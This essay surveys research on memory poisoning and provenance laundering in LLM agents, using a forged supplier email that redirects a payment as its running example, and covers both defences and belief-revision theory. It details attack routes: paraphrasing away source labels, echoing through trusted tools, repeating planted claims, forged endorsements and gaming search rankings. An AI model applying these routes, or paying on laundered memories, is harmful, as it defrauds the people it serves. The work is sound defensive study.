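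How often a model upgrades claims depends heavily on its instructions. Every model told to leave out provenance upgraded at least 92 per cent of the unauthorised claims it kept. Under LangMem's instructions, which tell the model to caveat reported claims, models upgraded 26 to 63 per cent. In a further test, Zhan and colleagues marked the claim as something the model had to store, and 56 per cent were upgraded. Telling the model to preserve the speaker and any doubt reduced this to 10 per cent. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the models, but the same change of instructions took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 56 per cent to under 1 per cent, which shows that it could keep the source when told to. GPT-5.4 mini fits their conclusion better, since it still upgraded 30 per cent.

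They also supplied memories directly to the seven models and recorded whether each model took the action:

| What the model saw | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Flat claim and a general warning | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Flat claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

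As the equation above predicts, models given identical text acted about equally often whether or not they had permission (first row). The general warning reduced both good and bad actions, much as Kwon's instruction to distrust did. Naming the source in words helped a little, but the models distinguished well between having and lacking permission only when they were given an explicit label and an explanation of what each label permits.

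Finally, Zhan and colleagues tested a full pipeline in which a second model traced each memory to the message it came from, and software turned that message's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 to none, without reducing legitimate ones. Legitimate requests still succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, partly because the summaries had left out many of the values the agent needed, which labels can't restore.

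### Training the summariser

Better instructions don't change the model's habits. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tries to change them by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to consolidate memories more reliably. The usual training signal is whether the agent eventually answers a question correctly. This is a poor measure of the memory's quality, because any of dozens of earlier edits may have caused a wrong answer, and the agent may answer correctly despite a bad edit.

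TRUSTMEM therefore checks every edit. A separate model, the verifier, sees a new piece of text, the proposed edit and the affected memories before and after. It scores the edit from 0 to 1 on whether it captures the important new information, leaves valid old memories alone and adds nothing unsupported. This score enters the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{act}} + 0.1R_{\text{ver}} + 0.05R_{\text{eff}} + 0.1R_{\text{type}}$$

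Here $R_{\text{task}}$ measures how well questions can be answered from the finished memory, $R_{\text{act}}$ whether the software can carry out the edit, $R_{\text{eff}}$ how short the memory is, and $R_{\text{type}}$ whether its content is specific. $R_{\text{ver}}$ is the verifier's score. The system also generates eight candidate edits at each step and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring edit to the lowest-scoring one, as judged by the verifier, if the gap between their scores is large enough.

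The trained model left out key information in 8.08 per cent of edits, distorted a fact in 0.14 per cent and invented one in 0.01 per cent. These rates are 40, 79 and 50 per cent lower than those of the best earlier system for each type of error. Dropping the verifier's score from the reward lowered overall task performance from 66.3 to 58.7. On HaluMem, a separate test of memory errors, the model still missed 49 per cent of the updates it should have made.

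Yang, Paul and colleagues didn't test whether this training prevents laundering, and it may not. The verifier's published instructions allow compression as long as important facts survive, and include nothing about hedges or sources. Given an email about account 9920, the edit "Supplier's account ends 9920" could well score highly, because it captures the new information and the text supports it. The reward for short memories also slightly encourages dropping "according to an email". A fourth check, on whether the edit makes a claim sound more certain or more official than its source, would fit easily into the design.

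### What a store has to keep

A store that is to avoid laundering needs to keep four things with each claim:

- **The original wording**, so that a person or a later process can see what the summary changed.
- **The degree of doubt**, preferably in the claim itself. When Kwon told the summariser to preserve hedges, wrong grants fell from 45 to 10 per cent, and confident statements from good sources stayed usable.
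- **The date**, in absolute form. LangMem stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week", which becomes less true every week.
- **The source**, because neither the wording nor the date shows whether the speaker had any right to settle the matter.

The format of a note affects whether its source and certainty survive the next round of summarising. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the source and certainty either in brackets or on separate labelled lines, and had a model compress them severely. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived 30 per cent of the time with labelled lines and 14 per cent with brackets. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56 and 41 per cent. A second set of 60 claims, with the prediction registered in advance, gave almost the same gap on Haiku. Making the note longer did not help on its own.

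Labelled lines did worst when sources disagreed, because the source line has room for only one source. Sources disagree about the supplier's accounts, so 4471 and 9920 need separate entries, each with its own source and date. Even the better format lost the doubt 44 per cent of the time on Sonnet, which is a good reason to keep these details in fields that the summariser can't rewrite.

Preserving doubt does little against an attacker who writes confidently. The email "We have changed banks; please use the account ending 9920" contains no hedge for a summariser to lose, so even a perfectly faithful store would record it with no doubt attached. Attackers can also forge endorsements. Kwon tried four, including "Verified by IT" and "HR has confirmed", and with each one, all five models wrongly granted 83 per cent of requests.

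The source is more useful here, provided the software records it. A note that 9920 came from an outside email remains accurate however confidently the email was written. But most models in Kwon's study ignored a source given in words, and those in Zhan and colleagues' study still acted without authority 40 per cent of the time when they could read one. For a payment, the recorded source therefore has to go to a check that can block the transaction, however the model interprets the note.

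## Source labels that survive rewriting

A check on payments works only if the record of a memory's source survives every summary and merge. The safest place for that record is a separate field that ordinary software fills in and the model can't edit.

### Labelling by channel

The software sets the label according to the channel through which a claim arrived. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, distinguishes four channels and gives each a level of authority:

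| Channel | Example | What a memory from it may do |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The finance manager types an instruction | Trigger an action |
| An authenticated tool | The company's supplier register returns an account number | Trigger an action |
| The agent itself | The agent writes a note after a task | Inform an answer |
| Outside content | An email, web page or document | Nothing on its own, though an answer may quote it with its source |

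The wording of a claim does not affect its source label. An email containing "[Finance-verified]" is still labelled as an email, so the forged endorsements that fooled all of Kwon's models have no effect. Louck tested attackers who knew the defence and planted such phrases, and none succeeded.

Wording can still count against a claim. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* describes a system that gives each observation a reliability of

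$$r = \min(\text{ceiling for the channel},\ \text{confidence of the content}),$$

so hesitant wording lowers trust, but confident wording can't lift it above the ceiling. In tests for *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), up to 50 false observations from a low-trust channel never overturned a belief that rested on four trusted ones. Without the difference in trust between channels, the attack succeeded every time.

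A source label can hold more than the channel a memory came through. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a store that records who created each memory, the protocol it came through, the writer's trust score at the time and every later modification. Such records also need protection against editing, but Wang and colleagues found few systems that reported tamper-evident records.

### The lowest-trust rule

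A label on the email does little good if the agent's note about the email counts as the agent's own. The usual remedy is to give a derived item $d$ the lowest trust level among its inputs:

$$\ell(d) = \min\{\ell(i_1), \ell(i_2), \ldots, \ell(i_n)\}$$

The idea goes back to Biba's 1977 work on integrity in computer systems. With outside content at the bottom, the agent above it, and users and authenticated tools at the top, the supplier's email fares as follows:

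1. The email arrives in the inbox, and the software labels it as outside content.
2. The agent writes "Supplier's new account ends 9920." The agent chose the words, but the email was an input, so the note is outside content too.
3. A consolidation pass merges this note with one the finance manager dictated, "Supplier bills monthly; account ends 4471." The result is "Supplier bills monthly; account ends 9920." One input came from outside, so the merged note gets the outside label.
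4. The agent sends 9920 to a trusted tool that checks account formats, and the tool returns "9920: valid". The tool is trusted but its input wasn't, so the reply also gets the outside label.

The third step has a cost. The monthly billing came from the finance manager, and it has now lost its authority because it shares a note with the emailed account number. Xu and colleagues, in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, avoid this by labelling each claim within a memory:

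$$\text{auth}(q, m) \le \min\{\text{auth}(o) : o \in \text{supp}(q)\}$$

Here $q$ is a claim in the memory $m$, and $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support it. The billing schedule keeps the manager's label, while 9920 gets the email's label. If the software can't tell which source supports a claim, it keeps all the candidates and uses the label of the least trusted one.

Untrusted information can also affect an action without appearing in it. For example, an agent's plan might include the step "if the supplier's email announces a new account, cancel the standing order". The cancellation contains no text from the email, but whether it happens depends on what the email says. The system in *SPA* (2026) therefore applies the label of the data in a condition to every step that depends on that condition.

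### Three laundering routes and one defence

Louck describes three ways an attacker can remove an untrusted label. The agent may summarise the planted text in its own words, as in the second step above. A trusted tool may repeat it, as in the fourth step. Or the attacker may plant several items that agree, so the claim seems to have independent support. Louck calls a defence malleable if any of these can raise a memory's authority without the consent of someone trusted.

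The proposed defence is TMA-NM, which appeared earlier in the comparison with SAFE-Mem. It combines channel labels with the lowest-trust rule and adds a gate in front of consequential actions. The gate takes the value that matters, such as the account to be paid, and works through these steps:

1. If no untrusted memory that the agent retrieved points to this value, allow the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources support the value, allow it.
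3. If the user has just authorised this exact action, use up the authorisation and allow it.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

An untrusted note gives the account as 9920 and no trusted source supports it, so the gate refuses the payment until somebody authorises it. The authorisation works once, for one tool, value and amount, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different account or a larger sum.

Louck backs the design with three theorems about a small model of agent memory. The model has three memory slots, allows at most two sessions and requires two supporting sources. A program called TLC checked the theorems by exploring every state the model could reach.

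- **Wording and erasable links aren't enough.** A gate is unsafe if it relies on a memory's wording, or on a record of its sources that a paraphrase can erase. TLC found a failure in three steps: store an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it.
- **The label has to be fixed when the memory is written.** With this feature switched off, the model reaches an unsafe state.
- **Fixed labels plus the gate are enough.** In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted memory authorises an action without two independent trusted sources or a fresh approval.

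The second theorem shows only that this design needs labels fixed when a memory is written, not that every design does. Three slots are also very few. To go further, Louck had TLC check that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, even from states the model never reaches. The argument that this covers any number of memories and sessions is still a hand proof.

Louck then compared five kinds of defence on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The attack rates below are the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

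| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Supported legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust scores based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage, which follows links between memories | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Tracking within a session only | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Two of the defences did nothing against laundering, since attacks succeeded 68 per cent of the time with or without them. Louck wrote the code for all the rival defences, to represent types of system rather than reproduce the original products. TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts by each laundering route, but with that many attempts the true success rate for a route could still be as high as about 2 per cent.

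The labels also survived real consolidation software. When Louck ran the agent with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded half the time without the defence and in none of 96 runs with it. The labels were in a separate record, so Mem0's changes to the text did not affect them.

The 100 per cent in the last column covers only legitimate actions that two trusted sources already supported. When the only source was untrusted, TMA-NM required confirmation every time, so a supplier that really had changed banks would have to wait for it. Li and colleagues found a much larger loss of memories. They also recorded a few successful attacks against TMA-NM, but they counted an attack as successful when an answer endorsed a planted memory, which Louck's gate doesn't try to prevent.

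### When the label is wrong

All of this depends on correct labels. Louck assumes that the software records the true channel and that attackers can't forge it. For tools, that requires authenticated connections or signed responses. The pre-filled links that Microsoft found show that the user's channel can fail too.

The problem is worse when a tool is compromised. Suppose a criminal breaks into the supplier register and replaces 4471 with 9920. Louck argues that requiring two independent sources limits the damage from any one compromised channel. In a test on three models, a planted value never passed the gate when one compromised source confirmed it, but passed 67 per cent of the time when two did. But the gate requires two sources only when an untrusted memory points to the value. If the false number comes from the register alone, it has a trusted label, so the gate allows the payment at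 the first step.

The provenance firewall that Xu and colleagues built would stop that payment. It ranks sources more finely, from unknown through outside content, trusted tools, user history and user confirmation to the system itself, and requires a minimum rank for each kind of action:

| Action | Lowest rank that can authorise it |
|---|---|
| Search or read | Outside content |
| Open a saved workflow or navigate to an account | User history |
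| Send, post, delete, pay or change a password | User confirmation |

A number from the register has only a tool's rank, which isn't enough to authorise a payment. The drawback is that 4471 isn't enough either, unless the user has confirmed it. Louck's gate, by contrast, would let the agent pay a number that the finance manager had only dictated.

Before each action, the firewall matches the values in the tool call to the memories they came from. A confirmed memory about something else therefore can't authorize the use of 9920. In one set of tests, summaries written by the model Qwen2.5-14B led to the attacker's action in 93 per cent of 30 cases. With the firewall, no attacks succeeded, and all 12 legitimate actions went through. Those 12 already had a recorded confirmation, so the result doesn't show how often the firewall would interrupt ordinary work.

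Xu and colleagues also deliberately damaged the labels. The firewall treats a missing label as unknown, so when 20 per cent of source labels were missing, no attacks got through, but only 81 per cent of legitimate actions succeeded. False labels were more dangerous than missing ones. 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded when 10 per cent of confirmations were forged, and 11.2 per cent succeeded when 10 per cent of actions were wrongly classed as low-risk.

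A memory with a correct source label can still misrepresent its source. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* gives the example of a $6,000 order for refreshments that the true record of permissions forbids but the agent's memory allows. The error arises during an ordinary update, without any outside text. An agent may also drop something the user said. If the finance manager writes "pay 9920" and then "wait until I've phoned them", a summary that keeps only the first message is still correctly labelled as coming from the user. The gate in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) guards against this within a session by requiring the user's complete messages, in order.

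### Whole sessions or single claims

The lowest-trust rule requires the software to identify the inputs, which is hard with a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the model processes its context as one stream of tokens that may combine several sources.

The cautious solution is to treat everything in the session as an input. Once the agent opens an outside email, every note from that session gets the outside label, including the finance manager's instruction to pay invoices on Fridays. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes this approach as sound but unusable.

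The problem also gets worse over time, because a minimum can only fall. *APPA* (2026) proves this for a single label that covers an agent's whole run. Security researchers call the effect label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which a system's size and how it distributed tools strongly affected how labels spread. Better design reduced the loss of usefulness but couldn't prevent it, so a system also needs an approved way to raise a label, such as the authorisation in Louck's gate.

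Finer labels avoid much of this loss. In *AgentKernel*, each memory takes its label only from the passages that support it. However, an attacker may write text that blurs where one source ends and another begins, so that a memory gets a more trusted label than it should.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, go further and estimate how much each source mattered. Their system links every new memory to the memories that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and only links above a threshold $\tau$ count:

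$$\text{risk}(c) = \max\{\text{risk}(p) : w(p,c) > \tau\}$$

Here $c$ is the new memory, $p$ is one of its parents, and risk ranges from 0 for trusted content to 3 for outside content. This applies the lowest-trust rule only to the parents that seem to have influenced $c$.

The system's gate also checks each value in a tool call separately. Ouyang and Hou tried it on 13 actions, such as bank transfers and emails, whose context mixed trusted and untrusted material. A gate that treated the whole context as untrusted completed none of them. Their gate completed nine and blocked the attacker's value in all 13. In some cases it repaired the call, replacing the attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill. For our invoice, it might replace 9920 with 4471, which is right if the email was forged but sends the money to the old account if the supplier has changed accounts.

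The threshold is the weak point, because the system treats a memory as trusted when no link exceeds it. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge model that scores the first rewriting at 0.9 and each later one at 70 per cent of the previous score. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth rewriting scores about 0.22, so the link no longer counts and the memory loses its outside label. An agent that consolidated its notes once a month could turn 9920 into a trusted number in five months without anyone checking it.

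The lineage defence in Louck's comparison has the same default, which the laundering attacks exploit by erasing the link. Changing the default to refusal cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78 per cent to zero, but attacks through a trusted tool still worked 74 per cent of the time. The gate also now refused every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

I don't think this settles the case against lineage, though.

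The attacks work only if a paraphrase can erase a memory's link to its source, and software can record that link without looking at the wording. In their main experiments, Ouyang and Hou gave every retrieved memory a weight of 1, and the outside label survived every rewriting. TMA-NM needs a similar record to trace a note back to an email. Counting every retrieved memory as a parent also means that harmless notes pick up the outside label more often. If the software fails to record a parent, the default setting treats the memory as trusted, and in Ouyang and Hou's tests the attack succeeded. A stricter setting, which refuses sensitive actions based on a memory with no recorded parent, stopped the attack but also blocked a legitimate email that the user had asked for directly.

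### Why a lower search rank can fail

Instead of blocking actions, some memory systems use the label to push untrusted memories down the search results. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_t \times \text{trust} + \text{other terms}$$

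Trust is 0 for outside content and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An outside memory therefore overtakes a trusted one, other things being equal, when its advantage in similarity exceeds

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}.$$

With the default weights, $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, this margin is 0.175. Karunanidhi had a model write false memories that reused the wording of likely questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. Raising $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowering $w_s$ to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544, enough to outweigh that advantage.

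The table shows the agent's accuracy on 120 questions about long chat histories. The agent scored 85.0 per cent when there were no false memories and all the evidence was trusted.

| What the store contained | No trust term | Default weights | Stronger trust term |
|---|---|---|---|
| False outside memories; everything else trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False outside memories and harmless outside content | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
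| No false memories, but the evidence came from outside | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The default weights made no measurable difference. Stronger weights helped against false memories, but the 70 per cent figure overstates their benefit because the harmless outside content never held an answer, so hiding it also removed distractions. When the evidence itself came from outside, the agent retrieved none of it for any question. An attacker could therefore hide true information from the search results by getting it labelled as outside content.

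In the supplier's case, a strong penalty could hide a genuine notice about 9920 behind old notes on delivery times and remittance slips. The agent would then pay 4471 without knowing there was anything to check.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because the advantage an attacker can gain is about as large as the ordinary differences in similarity between memories. That is plausible, but the experiments covered only two settings and one way of measuring similarity. The attack was also simple and did not adapt to the ranking, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

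### Penalty, reserved space or limit on action

A score penalty lets relevance make up for a doubtful origin, and an attacker can often supply the relevance. *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty to decide which memories a small device should keep or accept from other devices. Each memory's score is its expected value minus its expected harm, divided by its size in bytes, and a doubtful origin adds to the harm. In the paper's tests, this cut the attack success rate from 75 per cent to zero. But part of the penalty depends on whether the text resembles an injected instruction, and a memory such as "Supplier's new account ends 9920" does not resemble one.

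Reserving places for trusted memories avoids having to trade relevance against origin. If the agent retrieves 15 memories, the software might allow at most three from outside. A forged note could then never displace the 12 trusted memories, however well it matched the query, and a genuine email could still appear. Karunanidhi proposes such a quota but hasn't built one. An attacker who sends enough forged emails could still fill all three outside places and crowd out the genuine one.

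A limit on action applies only when the agent calls a tool and doesn't change the search results. Louck uses labels this way, as do Xu and colleagues. The agent can see both 4471 and 9920 and tell the finance manager that an email announced a change, but it can't pay 9920 because of that email. This protects the payment better than the other two uses of labels, because making the forged note more relevant or persuasive doesn't change what the limit allows.

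A gate on the agent's tools does not protect its answers. Louck reports that planted memories still biased answers at a high rate under every defence, including TMA-NM. If the finance manager asks for the supplier's account number and the agent replies "9920", the manager may make the payment by hand, which the gate cannot stop. The reply has to include the source too, as in "9920, according to an outside email that nobody has confirmed."

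## What belief-revision theory says about accepting new information

A source label shows where the number 9920 came from, but the agent still has to decide what to believe about the supplier's account when its notes already contain 4471. Philosophers and computer scientists study how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with them, a problem they call belief revision. Most of their work builds on AGM, a framework named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied how legal codes change when a new law may contradict old ones.

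### Adding, removing and revising

AGM represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language. A belief set $K$ contains every sentence that follows logically from its members, so $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$, where $\mathrm{Cn}$ means "all the logical consequences of". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways to change such a set:

- **Expansion**, $K + p$, adds the sentence $p$ and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing.
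- **Contraction**, $K \div p$, removes $p$, along with enough other sentences that $p$ no longer follows from the rest.
- **Revision**, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two. The agent first removes the negation of $p$, then adds $p$:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Suppose the agent believes that the supplier uses account 4471 and that the supplier uses only one account. These beliefs imply that the supplier doesn't use account 9920. To accept that it does, the agent must give up at least one of them. If it gives up the first, it will believe that the supplier uses only 9920. If it gives up the second, it will believe that the supplier uses both accounts. Both results are logically consistent, so AGM adds a selection function, which picks the sets of surviving beliefs most worth keeping.

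Any reasonable revision should satisfy six basic postulates:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K * p = \mathrm{Cn}(K * p)$ | The result includes everything that follows from it. |
| Success | $p \in K * p$ | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | $K * p \subseteq K + p$ | The agent adds nothing beyond the new information and what follows from it and the old beliefs. |
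| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K * p = K + p$ | If there is no conflict, the agent gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If $p$ is consistent, so is $K * p$ | The agent doesn't end up contradicting itself. |
| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, then $K * p = K * q$ | Wording makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates require that revising by "$p$ and $q$" give the same result as revising by $p$ and then adding $q$, provided $q$ doesn't conflict with the beliefs held after revising by $p$.

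Contraction has its own postulates, and the most disputed is Recovery, $K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$. Under Recovery, if the agent removes a belief and later adds it back, it must regain every other belief it lost in the removal. This could be dangerous for the payments agent. Suppose a forged email convinces it that the supplier has changed banks and now uses 9920. The finance manager spots the forgery, and the agent gives up the belief that the supplier has changed banks, which means giving up 9920 as well. A year later the supplier really changes banks, and the manager tells the agent. When the agent adds back the belief that the supplier has changed banks, Recovery requires it to believe again that the supplier uses 9920, the number from the forged email.

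Recovery doesn't always hold for a belief base, which is a set of sentences that the agent holds in their own right, without everything that follows from them. An agent's notes are much closer to a belief base than to a belief set, which is usually infinite.

### Why the newest claim wins

Success is the most controversial of the six revision postulates, and it is the wrong default for a memory that takes in unvetted text. It makes sense under an assumption stated in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021), that the new information is correct beyond any doubt while the old beliefs may be mistaken or outdated. An inbox doesn't meet that condition. *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change* (Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny, 2026) points out that an agent that follows Success will be wrong whenever its latest input is wrong, even after hundreds of correct ones. One email would outweigh thirty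 cleared payments to 4471. A consolidation pass that always keeps the latest value has the same weakness.

AGM notation also has no place for a claim's source. The input to $K * p$ is the sentence $p$, so "the supplier uses 9920" produces the same result whether it came from the finance manager or a stranger. The result doesn't record how the agent learned $p$ either, so a single revision is enough to lose the claim's origin. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) notes that the revised set contains $p$ but no sentence corresponding to "it was informed that $p$".

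Changing the input avoids part of this problem. The agent can revise its beliefs with the sentence "an email received on 3 March gives the account as 9920", which is true even if the email is a forgery. Accepting that sentence does no harm and doesn't conflict with 4471. The agent then needs a separate rule for deciding whether what an email states is true, and the whole question of trust falls under that rule.

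In belief-revision theory, revision is for new information about a world that has stayed the same. If a supplier has actually changed accounts, the theory calls for a different operation, called update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple way to keep the two apart by attaching a time to every sentence. "The supplier used account 4471 in January" and "the supplier used account 9920 in March" can both be true, so the agent can accept the second without discarding the first, though the dates don't show whether the second is true.

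### Deciding what to give up

Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed in 1988 that a reasoner should rank its beliefs by epistemic entrenchment and give up the least entrenched first. Write $p < q$ when $q$ is more entrenched than $p$. When the agent contracts by $p$ (and $p$ isn't a logical truth), it keeps a belief $q$ exactly when

$$p < (p \vee q),$$

that is, when it holds "$p$ or $q$" more firmly than $p$ alone. The ordering must obey several rules. One is that if $p$ implies $q$, then $q$ is at least as entrenched as $p$, since the agent can't give up $q$ and keep $p$.

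In AGM, entrenchment only determines which old beliefs the agent gives up. However firmly the agent believes that account 4471 is the supplier's, it must still accept that 9920 is. If it holds the belief about 4471 more firmly than its belief that the supplier uses only one account, it gives up the one-account belief and ends up with two accounts on file, one of which may belong to a thief.

The original reasons for ranking one belief above another don't fit this case well either. Gärdenfors wanted reasoners to keep the beliefs with the most explanatory power and informational value, so they would keep a law of nature over a single fact. A bank account number explains very little, but it is important to get right.

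### Refusing some inputs

Protecting 4471 therefore requires an operation that can reject new information. Researchers call this non-prioritised revision, because new information no longer takes priority over existing beliefs. In its simplest form, semi-revision, the agent adds the new sentence to its belief base, then restores consistency by dropping either that sentence or some older ones, whichever have less value.

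Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, protects a set of core beliefs that no input can remove, and the agent accepts a new sentence only if it is consistent with them. The core must be chosen carefully. If it contains "the supplier uses 4471" but not "the supplier uses only one account", then 9920 doesn't contradict it, so the agent accepts the new account, keeps the old one and drops the belief that there is only one. If the core contains both beliefs, the agent rejects the forged email, but it also rejects a genuine notice for as long as the core stays the same.

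Credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues developed in 2001, uses a set $C$ of credible sentences:

$$K ? p = \begin{cases} K * p & \text{if } p \in C \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent ignores any sentence that would destabilise its beliefs, giving up Success to preserve Consistency. The basic version can't distinguish the finance manager from a stranger, because $C$ contains sentences rather than sources. Software could keep a separate $C$ for each channel and exclude every sentence about payee accounts from the one for email.

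Messages often mix claims that deserve different treatment. An email might announce that a delivery will arrive on Tuesday and that the supplier now uses 9920. Selective revision allows the agent to accept part of it:

$$K \circ p = K * f(p)$$

Here $f$ turns the full message into the part worth accepting. Richard Booth and Aaron Hunter make this part depend on the source's expertise. For each source, they group the possible states of the world that the source isn't trusted to tell apart. If the agent trusts the supplier's mailbox on deliveries but not on bank accounts, it puts "Tuesday, 4471" and "Tuesday, 9920" in the same group for that mailbox. The agent then accepts only that the delivery will arrive on Tuesday, and it keeps its belief in 4471. A message from a source with no trusted expertise doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

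This comes closest to what an agent's memory needs, because trust depends on both the speaker and the subject. But as in credibility-limited revision, when the agent refuses a claim, its beliefs stay exactly as they were, so the tenth report of a new account has no more effect than the first. A tentative memory should be able to gain credibility before the agent relies on it.

### Ranks that change with each report

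AGM covers a single change and gives little guidance on sequences of changes, as Aravanis (2025) observes in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*. Two agents with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same new email because one was already close to changing its mind. A theory of repeated revision therefore has to track how plausible the agent finds possibilities it doesn't currently believe.

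Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for this in 1997. Underlying them is the idea that a report of $p$ may move the possibilities where $p$ is true relative to those where it is false, but shouldn't change the order within either group. The second postulate has a useful consequence for corrections:

$$\text{If } q \vdash \neg p, \text{ then } (K * p) * q = K * q$$

In words, if a later report $q$ rules out an earlier report $p$, the agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had if it had never received $p$. If it is beyond question that the supplier uses only one account, a correction back to 4471 cancels the forged email's effect on the agent's beliefs, though it can't cancel a payment made in the meantime.

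Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory gives each possible state of the world $w$ a rank $\kappa(w)$, a whole number that measures how strongly the agent disbelieves $w$. At least one state has rank 0. The rank of a claim is the lowest rank among the states where it is true. The agent believes a claim when its negation has a rank above 0.

In Spohn's method of revision, called conditionalisation, the agent lowers the new claim $p$ to rank 0 and sets its negation to a chosen rank $\alpha$:

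$$\kappa'(w) = \begin{cases} \kappa(w) - \kappa(p) & \text{if } p \text{ is true in } w \\ \kappa(w) - \kappa(\neg p) + \alpha & \text{if } p \text{ is false in } w \end{cases}$$

The difficulty is choosing $\alpha$. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2008), in *Improvement Operators*, point out that if the agent receives only the claim, someone has to supply a value for $\alpha$, and any choice may be arbitrary.

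Improvement operators change beliefs more cautiously than operators that satisfy Success, the requirement that an agent believe a new claim as soon as it receives it. Each time the agent receives a claim, an improvement operator makes that claim more plausible, but the agent doesn't have to believe it straight away. The only requirement is that some finite number of repetitions will be enough for the agent to believe it.

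Schwind and colleagues give a particularly simple version. Each report of $p$ adds 1 to the rank of every state where $p$ is false. The agent then subtracts the lowest rank from all of them, so that at least one state is back at 0. Suppose account 4471 starts at rank 0 and account 9920 at rank 3, and these are the only possibilities. The first report of 9920 raises 4471 to 1, and subtracting 1 from both leaves 4471 at 0 and 9920 at 2. Further reports have the following effect:

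| Reports of 9920 | Rank of 4471 | Rank of 9920 | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4471 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4471 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4471 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | One of the two, but not which |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 9920 |

The agent suspends belief after the third report and changes its belief after the fourth. A single report in favour of 4471 would then make the ranks equal again. The operator in the 2008 paper instead moves a claim past one occupied level at a time, regardless of the size of the gap. With only two possibilities, that operator would need one report to produce a tie and two to produce belief.

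*Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators*, by Booth, Fermé and colleagues, combines the two approaches. The agent accepts a credible claim at once, while a claim that isn't credible gains plausibility without becoming a belief. This is a fair description of promotion in an agent's memory. For example, a change that the finance manager confirms could take effect immediately, while one that arrives by email could remain tentative as it gains plausibility.

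### When repeats should count

The table doesn't show who sent the four reports. If they came from four independent people, the change of belief looks reasonable. If one forger sent all four, it took only three more emails to make the agent hand over the account. The agent's own copies of a claim would also count as reports unless the software filtered them out. A larger starting gap helps very little. At rank 100, a forger would need 101 emails, which a short script can send, but a genuine supplier would give up long before sending that many.

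Schwind and colleagues prove that an agent that counts reports will single out the true state of the world with probability approaching 1 as reports accumulate, provided the reports are independent and reliable. Reliable means that each report is more likely to be compatible with the true state than with any particular false one, by at least some fixed margin $\varepsilon$. A forger who repeats the same lie breaks both conditions, so the theorem offers no protection against memory poisoning.

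Even honest reports may be too few. Suppose the supplier really has moved to 9920, which starts three ranks behind. From the proof, the probability that 9920 still isn't ahead after $n$ reports is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(n\varepsilon - 3)^2}{2n}\right)$$

once $n\varepsilon$ exceeds 3. With a margin of 0.2, this gives 24 per cent after 100 reports and about 3 per cent after 200. The formula is a worst case. In simulations with 64 possible states, the agent settled on the truth after fewer than 50 reports on average when the margin was 0.2, and after no more than 200 when it was 0.1. But a supplier announces a new bank account once or twice. Counting works better for things an agent hears about often, such as whether a web service is running.

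By contrast, if the agent conditionalises twice on the same claim with the same $\alpha$, the second application changes nothing. Repeated emails therefore don't help the forger, but the first one has already succeeded, because conditionalisation puts 9920 at rank 0 immediately.

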